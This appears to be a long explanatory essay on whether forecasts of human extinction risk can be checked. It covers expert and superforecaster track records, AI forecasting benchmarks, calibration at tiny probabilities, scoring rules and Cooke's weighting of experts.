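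Agreement between different surveys is even weaker evidence. The median estimate was 5% among AI researchers in 2022 and 2023, and also in two surveys of the American public about extinction from all causes. Since the researchers and the public were answering different questions, the match seems to reflect a shared habit of writing 5% more than knowledge of the risk.

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the general AI Impacts question and averaged five runs of each. The answer was about 10%, the same as the median among AI researchers in December 2024. But the models were trained on text that presumably includes many discussions of these surveys, so the match is not independent support for 10%.

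Checking whether estimates are accurate normally requires known outcomes, which is why Karger's colleagues are studying questions about lightning and bee stings, where they know the answers. But a person who gave extinction a 5% chance on one form and a 1 in 15 million chance on the other was badly wrong at least once, whatever the true probability is. The experiment does not show which answer was worse, and both may have been far off.

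## Does short-term accuracy show whom to trust on the long term?

The XPT's superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, compared with the experts' 6%. One reason to prefer the superforecasters' figure is that they earned that name by predicting political and economic events better than thousands of other people, so they might be better at predicting extinction too.

The argument that short-term accuracy shows whom to trust on the long term assumes that forecasting skill lasts from one set of questions to the next, and that skill at predicting the next year or two carries over to events decades away, on subjects where the forecaster has no record. There is good evidence for the first assumption but much less for the second.

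### How superforecasters got their name

For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock asked specialists in world politics for the probabilities of events over the next one, three or five years, both inside and outside their own fields. The specialists struggled to beat outsiders on their own subjects. They also had trouble beating simple extrapolation from past frequencies when predicting economic indicators and changes of leader or policy.

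The experts beat chance, although their accuracy fell as the events they were predicting got further away. Reviewers often concluded that experts do no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts, which Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) call an exaggeration in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

In 2011 Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered a four-year forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services. According to *Asking Better Questions* (2023), they picked the top 2% of their volunteers, called them superforecasters and put them in teams. The teams won easily, even against intelligence analysts.

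Forecasters can also reach the top 2% by luck. If 10,000 people each guessed 20 coin tosses, about 200 would get 15 or more right, but those 200 would average ten on the next 20. Superforecasters consistently did better than other forecasters, so luck can't be the whole explanation. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* gives a Brier score of 0.146 for superforecasters' combined forecasts and 0.195 for regular forecasters'. Always saying 50% would score 0.25. Some of the superforecasters' advantage may come from working in teams, where they could correct one another.

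### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

Old long-range forecasts are often hard to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. The true figure was a little over 6 billion. Whether that was a good forecast depends on how large an error the forecasters expected, and the quoted sentence gives no range or probability. People also tend to remember the most striking cases, such as John Maynard Keynes's warning in 1919 about what the peace terms would do to Germany.

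Tetlock had better data from a sideline to his main project. He had asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, and back the declaration with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about secessions and border changes. By 2022 he and his colleagues could score all the forecasts.

They counted people as experts if the subject was a large part of their work. On nuclear weapons, the experts had an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for everyone else. On borders, the experts scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

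In a reply to commentators, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), the same researchers measured how well each group told the countries apart. Their measure amounts to the chance that a country that went nuclear was given a higher probability than one that did not, so guessing would score 50%. The experts scored 98% over five years and 97% over 25, while the others' score fell from 93% to 89%. On borders, accuracy fell from 86% to 75%.

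The average 25-year forecasts show where the experts gained their advantage.

| Country | Declared itself a nuclear power by 2022? | Experts | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | 75% | 54% |
| North Korea | Yes | 72% | 52% |
| Pakistan | Yes | 71% | 51% |
| Iran | No | 52% | 46% |
| Iraq | No | 37% | 49% |
| Saudi Arabia | No | 6% | 14% |
| South Korea | No | 5% | 10% |

This is evidence that some people can forecast 25 years ahead, but there is very little of it. Only three countries changed status, and Tetlock asked about India only in 1988, when he had four experts. He and his colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, and they concede that a sceptic could say they asked easy questions about a quiet period of history.

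The political scientist Daniel Treisman, one of the commentators, suggested that expertise helped with nuclear weapons but not with borders because it helps most when events follow causes that are regular enough to learn but not obvious to everyone. A country needs certain technology, money and a motive to acquire nuclear weapons, and a specialist can look for all of these. Borders change for reasons that differ from one country to the next. Most of the proposed routes to extinction look more like the border questions, and they are even harder to forecast because none has ever happened.

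The study also compared specialists with generalists, so it did not test whether the best short-range forecasters were also the best long-range ones. The specialists did better on nuclear weapons over both five and 25 years, which suggests that skill can last on a single subject. Since the best long-range evidence favours specialists, it weakens the case for preferring the superforecasters' 1% because of their record.

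### What a quiet decade proves

In 1997 Tetlock also asked for the chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat. The proliferation experts gave 5% for the next ten years and 11% for the next 25, while the others gave 13% and 18%. Nobody had used one by 2022, so the experts scored better. But the two groups gave 40% and 42% for the next 100 years, so knowing which group did better over the first 25 barely helps a reader estimate the risk over the full century.

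The experts also scored better because they gave lower probabilities to something that didn't happen. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had happened before 2007, the experts' Brier score would have been 0.85 and the others' 0.73. Lower is better, so the experts would have scored worse. Until a catastrophe happens, whoever gives it the lowest probability has the best score. The superforecasters, who gave 1%, will therefore keep outscoring the experts, who gave 6%, for as long as humanity survives, even if 6% is right.

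Checking a single forecast against its outcome reveals little about the forecasters, as an older survey shows. In 2005 the office of Richard Lugar, a US senator who worked on arms control, surveyed 85 national-security experts about weapons of mass destruction. On average they gave about a 29% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. No attack took place, but that was the more likely result even if the chance really was 29%, so it is little evidence that the experts were alarmist.

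Suppose a reader in 2005 thought it equally likely that the true chance was 29% per decade or 1% per decade. A peaceful decade has a probability of 71% on the first view and 99% on the second, so by 2015 she should have favoured the lower figure by

$$\frac{0.99}{0.71} \approx 1.4$$

to one. That would raise her confidence in it from 50% to 58%. She would need nine peaceful decades in a row to reach 95%.

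An average can also hide very different answers. If one of the experts had said 95%, the peaceful decade would count against that person by about 20 to one, but it is only weak evidence about the accuracy of those who gave moderate figures.

### The first results from the XPT

The XPT let its organisers compare participants' short-term accuracy with their beliefs about extinction. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. They covered subjects such as AI benchmarks, renewable energy, carbon capture and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

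Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. The table shows the average probability each group had assigned to each of four results that later occurred. Three are scores that language models reached on standard tests, and the fourth is gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
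|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to one, the product of their ratios. But a single fact, that language models improved faster than expected, could explain all four. Treated as one surprise, they favour that view by between two to one and four to one.

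Both groups were too hopeful about climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 320,000 from the superforecasters and 600,000 from the experts.

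In all six of these cases, the experts had expected more progress than the superforecasters. The experts were more accurate where progress was fast and less accurate where it was slow. Six results are too few to tell whether the experts knew something about AI that the superforecasters didn't, or expected more progress simply because people tend to expect more from the field they work in.

Someone who is right about the speed of AI progress may still be wrong about its dangers. Even when both groups assumed that AGI had arrived by 2070, the experts' median probability of extinction was six times the superforecasters'. None of the resolved questions is directly relevant to that disagreement.

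Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. They did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

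The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule that predicts no change would be right about extinction every year until extinction happened, so its accuracy on these questions is no reason to trust it on extinction. For the same reason, the superforecasters' record on other short-range questions may not show that their extinction estimates are reliable.

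### What the missing correlation can exclude

The institute then checked whether participants' accuracy on the 38 questions correlated with their estimates of the long-term risks. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The more accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so the result makes it unlikely that *measured* accuracy and beliefs about risk are strongly related. But a score on 38 questions is a mixture of skill and luck, and luck weakens any correlation. If $R$ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting skill, then, roughly,

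$$r_{\text{measured}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R}.$$

If skill accounts for a quarter of the variation, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and belief would show up as 0.15 and might easily go unnoticed. If skill accounts for only a tenth, even a true correlation of 0.47 would show up as 0.15. $R$ could be low for these questions because several of them depended on the same few developments, such as the rapid progress of language models.

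The XPT's participants were also a skilled group, and correlations tend to be weaker when everyone in a sample is similar. The result therefore makes a very strong relationship unlikely but is consistent with a moderate one in either direction. It gives no reason to prefer the superforecasters' figure or the experts' based on short-term accuracy.

More of the XPT's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%, so the result will favour the experts by nine to one if he has, but the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one if he hasn't. The LEAP panel's forecast of how much American work AI will assist will also resolve in 2030. The institute hopes to learn from the XPT's 2030 questions whether people who are accurate over five to eight years hold different views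 about extinction, which would be a closer test than anything available now.

### Do AI forecasters have a better record?

A computer program can answer thousands of questions, so it could build a track record much faster than a person. Since at least 2024, researchers have disagreed about whether AI systems can match the best human forecasters.

Much of the recent argument is about ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems whose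 accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The best of these systems came from the company Cassi AI.

"Statistically indistinguishable" can mean that two forecasters are equally good or that there is too little data to tell them apart. The superforecasters had answered ForecastBench's questions only once, in July 2024, so the institute had to compare forecasts made on different questions at different times. It listed this among its caveats and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

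Other comparisons have favoured people. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of tests run by the forecasting site Metaculus, describes four quarterly contests in which a team of the site's best human forecasters beat a team of the best AI systems, although one of the margins was not statistically significant. The last contest was in the second quarter of 2025, so the results don't rule out that AI systems had caught up a year later. But as of May 2026, the site's leaderboard still had its top forecasters ahead of every individual AI system.

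In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) raises a different problem with ForecastBench. On questions taken from markets, the AI systems and the superforecasters could see a recent market price. Dominus compared the scores of 527 entries with what each would have scored by copying that price. He found that 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better once he allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each seemed to improve on the price when he tested them separately.

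Access to the market price greatly improved the forecasts. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, the institute's baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9, while the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. Much of what the two leaders have in common may therefore be that they started from a good number and adjusted it sensibly. Human extinction has no comparable price because nobody could collect the winnings from a bet on it, so forecasters would lack the most useful information they had on this half of the test.

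Even a clear win for AI systems would only show skill on short-term questions. Any of the superforecasters' 2024 questions that had resolved by August 2026 had done so within about two years. Trusting an AI system about 2100 would require assuming that this skill carries over to long-term questions, just as trusting superforecasters does.

In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander thinks the best human forecasters and the best AI systems are now too close to tell which is better. He asked two AI systems for the chance that Americans will get half as many colds by 2040. Their estimates were 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5% to 10%. The agreement is encouraging, but all three may have relied on the same published evidence, and nobody will know who was right until 2040.

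Alexander also asked the systems about a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, which his own movement is working towards. They gave it 1% and 2.2%. He decided that the question was probably outside what they are good at, and admitted that it looked bad to reject the first forecast that challenged his views. His reason is respectable, because there is less evidence about how such systems handle long-term or very unusual events, but it would apply equally to a forecast he liked. To use a track record fairly, he would have to decide which questions it covers before seeing the forecasts.

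AI systems may eventually let researchers test long-range forecasting skill without waiting decades for the outcomes. Researchers could train a model only on text written before 1997, ask it Tetlock's questions about nuclear weapons and borders, and score the answers the same day. Today's leading models are unsuitable because their training data covers what happened next, and *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that they can't keep that information out of their forecasts. With a suitable model, researchers could score thousands of 25-year forecasts on many subjects and see whether accuracy on one-year questions predicted accuracy on the longer ones. The test would still include no extinctions, so it could show this only for other kinds of events.

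## Can calibration be tested for very small probabilities?

The XPT's experts gave a 0.02% probability of extinction caused by AI by 2030, and its superforecasters gave 0.0001%. Organisers can't check these figures directly, but they could collect other events to which the same people give such tiny probabilities and see whether those events happen about as often as forecast.

Suppose a forecaster gives the same probability $p$ to $n$ independent events. If she is right about $p$, the chance that none of them happens is

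$$(1-p)^n.$$

If 300 independent events each have a 1% chance of happening, the chance that none of them happens is 4.9%. Statisticians often reject a hypothesis if it gives less than a 5% chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, so 300 events without an occurrence are just enough to reject 1% as too high. As a rule of thumb, the number of events needed is three divided by the probability. Rejecting 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 events without an occurrence, rejecting the experts' 0.02% takes about 15,000, and rejecting the superforecasters' 0.0001% takes about three million.

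Those numbers are minimums. If each event has a 0.1% chance, at least one of 300 will occur 26% of the time, and the organiser then cannot reject a probability of 1%. Detecting forecasts that are too low can take far less evidence. If a forecaster gives one in a million to each of 300 events and one of them happens, either her forecasts were too low or she was very unlucky, since the chance of this was 0.03% by her own estimates.

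The arithmetic also assumes that the events are independent. Suppose the 300 questions come in 30 groups of ten, and the events in each group either all happen or none do. The chance of seeing none is then $0.99^{30}$, or 74%, if 1% is exactly right. An organiser who asked whether each of 300 cities would suffer a nuclear attack next year would have this problem, because most of the answers would depend on whether there was a war.

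### Two forecasters who differ only below 1%

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no realistic track record could show that a forecaster overestimates rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of everything they forecast. F always reports it. G reports it too unless it is below 1%, in which case he reports 1%, even for an event whose true probability is one in a million. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They say each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G.

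The numbers are so large because F and G hardly differ. Write $\epsilon$ for G's floor of 0.01. They give different answers only when the true probability $p$ is below $\epsilon$, and F's expected advantage on such a question under the Brier score is $(\epsilon - p)^2$. That averages $\epsilon^2/3$ over the low questions. Only 1% of questions are that low, so the average advantage over all questions is

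$$\frac{\epsilon^3}{3} \approx 0.00000033.$$

Under the logarithmic score, F's expected advantage on a low question is

$$p \ln\frac{p}{\epsilon} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\epsilon},$$

which averages about $\epsilon/4$. Over all questions the advantage is about $\epsilon^2/4$, or 0.000025.

Luck affects the scores far more than this. If $V$ is the variance of a forecaster's score on a single question and $d$ is F's average advantage, then F has a 95% chance of finishing ahead when

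$$n = \frac{1.645^2 \times 2V}{d^2}.$$

The variance is 0.25 for the logarithmic score and 0.039 for the Brier score. The formula then gives about two billion forecasts each with the logarithmic score and about two trillion each with the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor's figures are somewhat lower because they left out the constants and calculated only the order of magnitude.

However, the formula assumes that F and G forecast different sets of events, so F might lose simply because his events turned out more surprisingly than G's. If a tournament gives both forecasters the same questions, as the XPT did, most of that luck cancels out, because F and G give identical forecasts on 99% of the questions and get identical scores on them. The organiser can then replace $2V$ in the formula with the variance of the difference between their scores, which is about 0.000025 for the logarithmic score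 and 0.0000000033 for the Brier score.

| Questions | Needed under the logarithmic score | Needed under the Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different for F and G, true probabilities from 0 to 100% | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same for both, true probabilities from 0 to 100% | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Same for both, all true probabilities below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

The figures for shared questions should be roughly a quarter to a third higher. The formula assumes that luck follows a bell curve, but here a few rare events decide the result. About 1,400 low-probability questions would be enough under the logarithmic score. G's forecasts imply that 14 of those events will happen, but on average only seven would.

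The organiser can find the low-probability questions without knowing the true probabilities, by picking the ones to which G gave 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of overestimation "simply empirically undetectable", which is too strong for a floor of 1%. The phrase better fits an ordinary track record, in which questions with tiny probabilities are a small minority and have little effect on the total score.

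Lower floors are much harder to detect. Under the logarithmic score, the number of shared questions needed is about 11 divided by the floor, provided that every true probability is below the floor. To detect a forecaster who never goes below one in 10,000, the organiser would need more than 100,000 such questions, and for a floor of one in a million, more than ten million.

### Where would the questions come from?

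Forecasting sites have built up fairly long records, but not long enough to test very small probabilities. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, obtained all 2,018 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus that had a verified outcome as of August 2024. Many of them, such as who would win the 2023 Super Bowl, have little in common with extinction.

Organisers could write new questions about disasters, but the more closely the events resemble extinction, the fewer independent ones they are likely to find. They could ask every year whether each of 200 countries will have an epidemic that kills 1% of its people that year, which would give 1,000 outcomes in five years. But an epidemic that bad would probably cross borders, so the outcomes would not be independent. Smaller disasters, such as dam failures, are more nearly independent but less like a global catastrophe.

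Even a huge dataset can leave calibration uncertain when many of the observations depend on the same events. On the betting market Polymarket, people trade tokens that pay a dollar if a stated event happens, so a price of 8 cents corresponds roughly to a probability of 8%. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analyses 100.7 million purchases at under 10 cents. Its results imply that the average token cost about 1.2 cents and that slightly under 1% of the tokens paid out. The 95% confidence interval for the payout rate runs from about 0.6% to 1.3%, so it is still unclear whether the prices were too high. The purchases provide far less independent evidence than their number suggests, because a single election can decide the outcome of a huge number of them.

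The answer also depends on how the researchers group the bets. Polymarket lists related questions together, such as separate markets for each candidate in a presidential election. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe gave every market equal weight, bets below 10 cents lost 6.3% on average, which suggests that people overestimate unlikely events. When they instead gave each group of related markets equal weight, the same bets gained 4.1%. The results changed because groups with many markets tended to have lower returns.

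Returns can also show errors that are hard to see on a calibration chart. When every market is weighted equally, the cheap tokens paid out 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied, although buyers lost money on average. A return divides the error by the price, so a small error on a very cheap token has a large effect. On a chart, 0.1% and 0.01% are almost the same point, but people who disagree about extinction risk are arguing about tenfold differences like this one.

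Accuracy at low probabilities varies by subject too. With every market weighted equally, bets below 10 cents on politics lost 16%, while similar bets on sport gained 2%, a result that could easily be chance. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) cites an earlier study of 300,000 contracts on Kalshi, another prediction market, that also found long shots overpriced. It also cites research that found them underpriced in some baseball and hockey betting. If calibration on long shots doesn't carry over from hockey to elections, there is little reason to expect it to carry over from either to extinction. Prices are also an imperfect measure of belief, since some people buy long shots for fun.

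Forecasters show some skill with probabilities of a few per cent. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist quoted by the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, found that forecasters gained the most from giving precise numbers when the probabilities were very small. He gives the example of distinguishing 5% from 2%. But 2% is still 20,000 times the superforecasters' figure for AI extinction by 2030.

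Calibration could be tested at smaller probabilities using questions with known answers. In a 2023 post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Avital Morris describes a plan to have top forecasters estimate very small probabilities in simulated worlds. A computer could run such a world millions of times and count how often a rare disaster occurred, which would give the organisers a true probability to score the forecasts against. The institute also wanted to check whether forecasters' tiny probabilities contradict each other, and to try asking them whether a risk is larger or smaller than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning.

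Morris and the institute say such tests are needed because people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but tend to overestimate its probability when asked to think about it. Asking people about extinction in a survey may therefore raise their estimates. A simulation could measure that effect. Good results would show that a forecaster can handle tiny probabilities when the rules of the world are available to study, but not that anyone knows the rules that matter for extinction.

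### Forecasts of how bad things could get

A forecaster can give a whole distribution, such as a probability for every possible death toll from epidemics next year. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that no proper scoring rule can be relied on to show who is right about the worst outcomes, even if thousands of these forecasts are scored.

Take a correct forecast $G$ and another forecast $F$ that makes enormous death tolls far more likely. Now mix them, with a small weight $\lambda$ on $F$. The mixture's expected score is worse than the correct forecast's by at most

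$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} \times \text{a fixed amount},$$

so a small enough $\lambda$ makes the difference as small as anyone likes. Yet however small $\lambda$ is, the mixture still greatly exaggerates the chance of the very largest death tolls. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) strengthens this result.

The proof does not rule out testing yes-or-no forecasts, because the expected scores for 1% and 0.1% differ by a fixed amount that enough questions will reveal. But it is a reason not to trust someone's estimate of the chance of a billion deaths just because their distributions did well on ordinary epidemics.

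### Do scoring rules reward high guesses?

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules encourage higher estimates. The logarithmic score's penalty for overestimating a rare event is very small compared with its infinite penalty for giving 0% to an event that then happens. They conclude that a forecaster with only a range in mind should rationally report the higher end.

Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that some risk is one in 10,000 and a 10% chance that it is one in ten. The probability she should give to the event is the average of the two, weighted by how likely she thinks each is:

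$$0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.1 \times 0.1 \approx 1\%.$$

Her expected penalty under the logarithmic score is about 0.056 if she reports 1%, 0.093 if she reports one in 10,000, and 0.128 if she reports one in ten, the higher end of her range. Under any proper scoring rule, the only part of her uncertainty that affects her expected score on a yes-or-no question is her average probability, so she does best by reporting that average.

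In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a proper scoring rule rewards reporting the mean, but suggest that the median may be closer to what people think of as a "true belief". In this example the median is one in 10,000, a hundredth of the mean, which helps to explain why a forecaster's number can look inflated. But her credence that the event will happen is the mean. If she faced a thousand unrelated risks and felt the same way about each, she should expect about ten of the events to happen, whereas using the median she would expect only 0.1.

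Forecasters who want something other than the best expected score may still distort their answers. Someone who fears the embarrassment of one bad miss has a reason to overstate the probability, and someone who wants to win a short contest may understate it and hope that nothing happens. Lehmann describes another incentive, based on timing. If an event can happen at any moment before a deadline, a forecaster who gave it a high probability may collect her reward early, while one who gave it a low probability has to wait until the deadline. Impatient forecasters might therefore exaggerate the chance of an early event.

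### Events that arrive early

Timing can also make well-calibrated forecasts look wrong. Questions such as "Will this happen by 2100?" can resolve as "yes" at any time, but usually as "no" only at the deadline. A calibration chart drawn before then includes the events that have already happened and leaves out those that may never happen.

Suppose that in 2022 a forecaster gave each of 1,000 unrelated disasters a 1% chance of happening by 2100, and that she was right, with the risk spread evenly over the period. By 2030, about one of them will have happened, and the other questions will still be open. If the organiser scores only resolved questions, events she gave 1% will seem to happen 100% of the time. If the organiser counts open questions as "no", those events will seem to happen only 0.1% of the time, and her forecasts will look ten times too high. A fair test would compare that 0.1%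 with the probability she would have given for each disaster happening by 2030, which is also about 0.1%.

Lehmann demonstrated the first of these errors by simulating 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew all the true probabilities. The forecaster's probabilities looked too low until the last deadline had passed, when they matched the frequencies. In the Metaculus data, only 35 of the 2,018 events had deadlines after the data were collected, but including them raised the frequency of "yes" outcomes relative to the forecasts by 1.47 percentage points. That error is small for forecasts near 50%, but it would be almost 15 times the size of a 0.1% forecast. Metaculus corrects for it in its published track record.

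In 2008 the US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake forecasts for California. In 2019 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck near Ridgecrest, in an area where the survey had given less than a 10% chance of one above 6.7. The forecasts can't be judged by that earthquake alone, because many other areas given low probabilities have had no such earthquake so far, and they will not count as successes until 2038.

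The simplest remedy is to leave out every question whose deadline hasn't passed, even if the answer is known. Lehmann prefers to ask forecasters for a probability for each year, so that an organiser can check the forecasts for years that have passed. The XPT partly did this by asking about 2030, 2050 and 2100 separately.

### What survival shows

Humanity has survived 81 years with nuclear weapons. If each year is treated as an independent trial, 81 non-events are enough to reject an annual extinction risk above about 3.6%. That annual risk would amount to more than 97% over a century, so survival rules out only the most extreme views. The XPT experts' estimate of 6% by 2100 is equivalent to about 0.08% a year, and rejecting it would take roughly 3,800 years of survival. Dangers that depend on technology nobody has built yet have no survival record to test estimates against.

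Even those 81 years may be weaker evidence than they seem because, as Beard and colleagues caution, nobody could look back on an extinction. Lehmann mentions the well-known parallel of military aircraft, where engineers could study damage only on the planes that returned. In its strongest form, the caution implies that survival is no evidence at all about how large the risk was.

That conclusion doesn't follow if there are many worlds like ours. Suppose there were 1,000 inhabited planets, half with a 90% risk of extinction per century and half with a 10% risk. After a century, about 50 of the dangerous planets and 450 of the safer ones would still have inhabitants. Every survivor would see a clean record, but nine-tenths of the surviving planets would be safer ones, so a survivor who didn't know which kind she lived on would have good reason to think it was a safer one. It is less clear whether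 the same reasoning works when there is only one planet and the uncertainty is about which kind it is. We can use the 3.6% limit only if it does.

Catastrophes that leave many survivors largely avoid this difficulty. If a war or an engineered plague had killed a tenth of humanity since 1945, billions of people would still be alive to record it. None has, which is evidence about the risk of events that meet the XPT's threshold for a global catastrophe, but 81 years without one can't rule out a risk of 3% a year.

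## Can other measures of skill replace missing outcomes?

Nobody can score forecasts of extinction against outcomes, so researchers have looked for other evidence of who forecasts well. The mathematician Roger Cooke tests experts on questions from their own field whose answers he can check, and gives more weight to those who do well. Karger, Tetlock and their colleagues pay skilled forecasters to predict one another's forecasts. Both methods can produce scores within weeks, but the scores are useful only if the skill they measure also helps people estimate the chance of extinction.

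### How Cooke's model weights experts

In Cooke's method, which he calls the classical model, an analyst mixes the questions she wants answered with seed questions, whose answers she knows or will soon know but the experts don't. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a study of food-borne illness for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The analysts asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the correct answer was 200).

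An expert answers each question with three numbers, the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. She should think there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the lowest number, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the highest. These numbers divide the possible values into four intervals. If her percentages are right, over many questions about 5% of the true values will fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest.

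Suppose ten seed questions have answers between 0 and 100, and the true values are 12, 27, 35, 44, 48, 53, 58, 66, 74 and 91. Expert A gives 20, 50 and 80 every time, and Expert B gives 40, 50 and 60. Real experts would vary their answers, but constant ones are easier to count. The two experts share a middle estimate and differ only in how sure they are. Each expert's three estimates divide the range into four intervals, which contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true values for A and 3, 2, 2 and 3 for B.

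To measure how far these counts are from what the percentages imply, write $s_i$ for the share of true values in each interval, $p_i$ for the expected share and $N$ for the number of questions. The mismatch is

$$D = 2N \sum_i s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}.$$

A perfect match would give a mismatch of zero. A's is about 0.9 and B's is about 15. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance, which the analyst calculates using the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A scores 0.83, so her mismatch could easily be due to chance, while B scores 0.0018.

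An expert could get a good calibration score with ranges too wide to be useful, so the model also rewards narrow ones. Write $r_i$ for the share of the scale that each interval covers. A's intervals cover 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% of the scale, and B's cover 40%, 10%, 10% and 40%. The information score is

$$I = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{r_i}.$$

B scores five times as high as A because he puts 90% of his probability into a fifth of the scale. The analyst multiplies each expert's two scores and weights the experts in proportion to the products.

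| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True values in each interval | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| Product | 0.19 | 0.0021 |
| Weight with no cut-off | 99% | 1% |
| Weight with a cut-off at 0.05 | 100% | 0% |

The cut-off removes experts whose calibration score is too low, however narrow their ranges are. The analyst usually picks the cut-off that gives the weighted combination its best score on the seed questions. The cut-off and the multiplication together ensure that experts do best in the long run by reporting what they believe. If B's narrow ranges had contained as many true values as A's wide ones, B would have received five times A's weight.

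Calibration dominates the product because it varies so much. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that in a panel of five experts answering ten seed questions, the best calibration score is typically about 10,000 times the worst. Overconfidence like B's is also common. *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, also by Colson and Cooke, reports that in 33 studies that used the model between 2006 and early 2015, fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate.

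### Tests on held-back questions

Colson and Cooke scored the weighted combinations on the same seed questions that had set the weights. The combinations beat a plain average of the experts' distributions in 32 of the 33 studies. This is weak evidence that the weights would help with new questions, because the analysts had chosen them to do well on the seed questions. The decision analyst Robert Clemen had already run a stricter test on 14 studies. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and tested them on the question he had removed. The weighted combination beat the plain average in nine studies. If the two methods were equally good, it would win at least nine about 21% of the time. Other researchers ran similar tests on more studies and got mixed results.

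Cooke (2013) replied in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* that removing one question at a time is unfair to the weighted combination. In the paper's example, two experts forecast a coin. One gives heads an 80% chance and the other gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they have equal weight and the combined forecast is 50%. If one of the tails is removed, the expert who favours heads gets four times the other's weight, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. A missing head also gets only 32%, so the combination does badly every time.

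The coin example exaggerates the problem because it requires exactly as many heads as tails. If the score is a sum over the tosses, the unfairness averages out over many random samples. But the example still shows how unstable weights can be when they depend on a few questions.

Colson and Cooke therefore used four fifths of the seed questions to set the weights and the remaining fifth to test them. Ten questions can be split this way in 45 ways, and they averaged the results over all 45. The weighted combination beat the plain average in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times by chance. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi later extended the count to 42 of 49.

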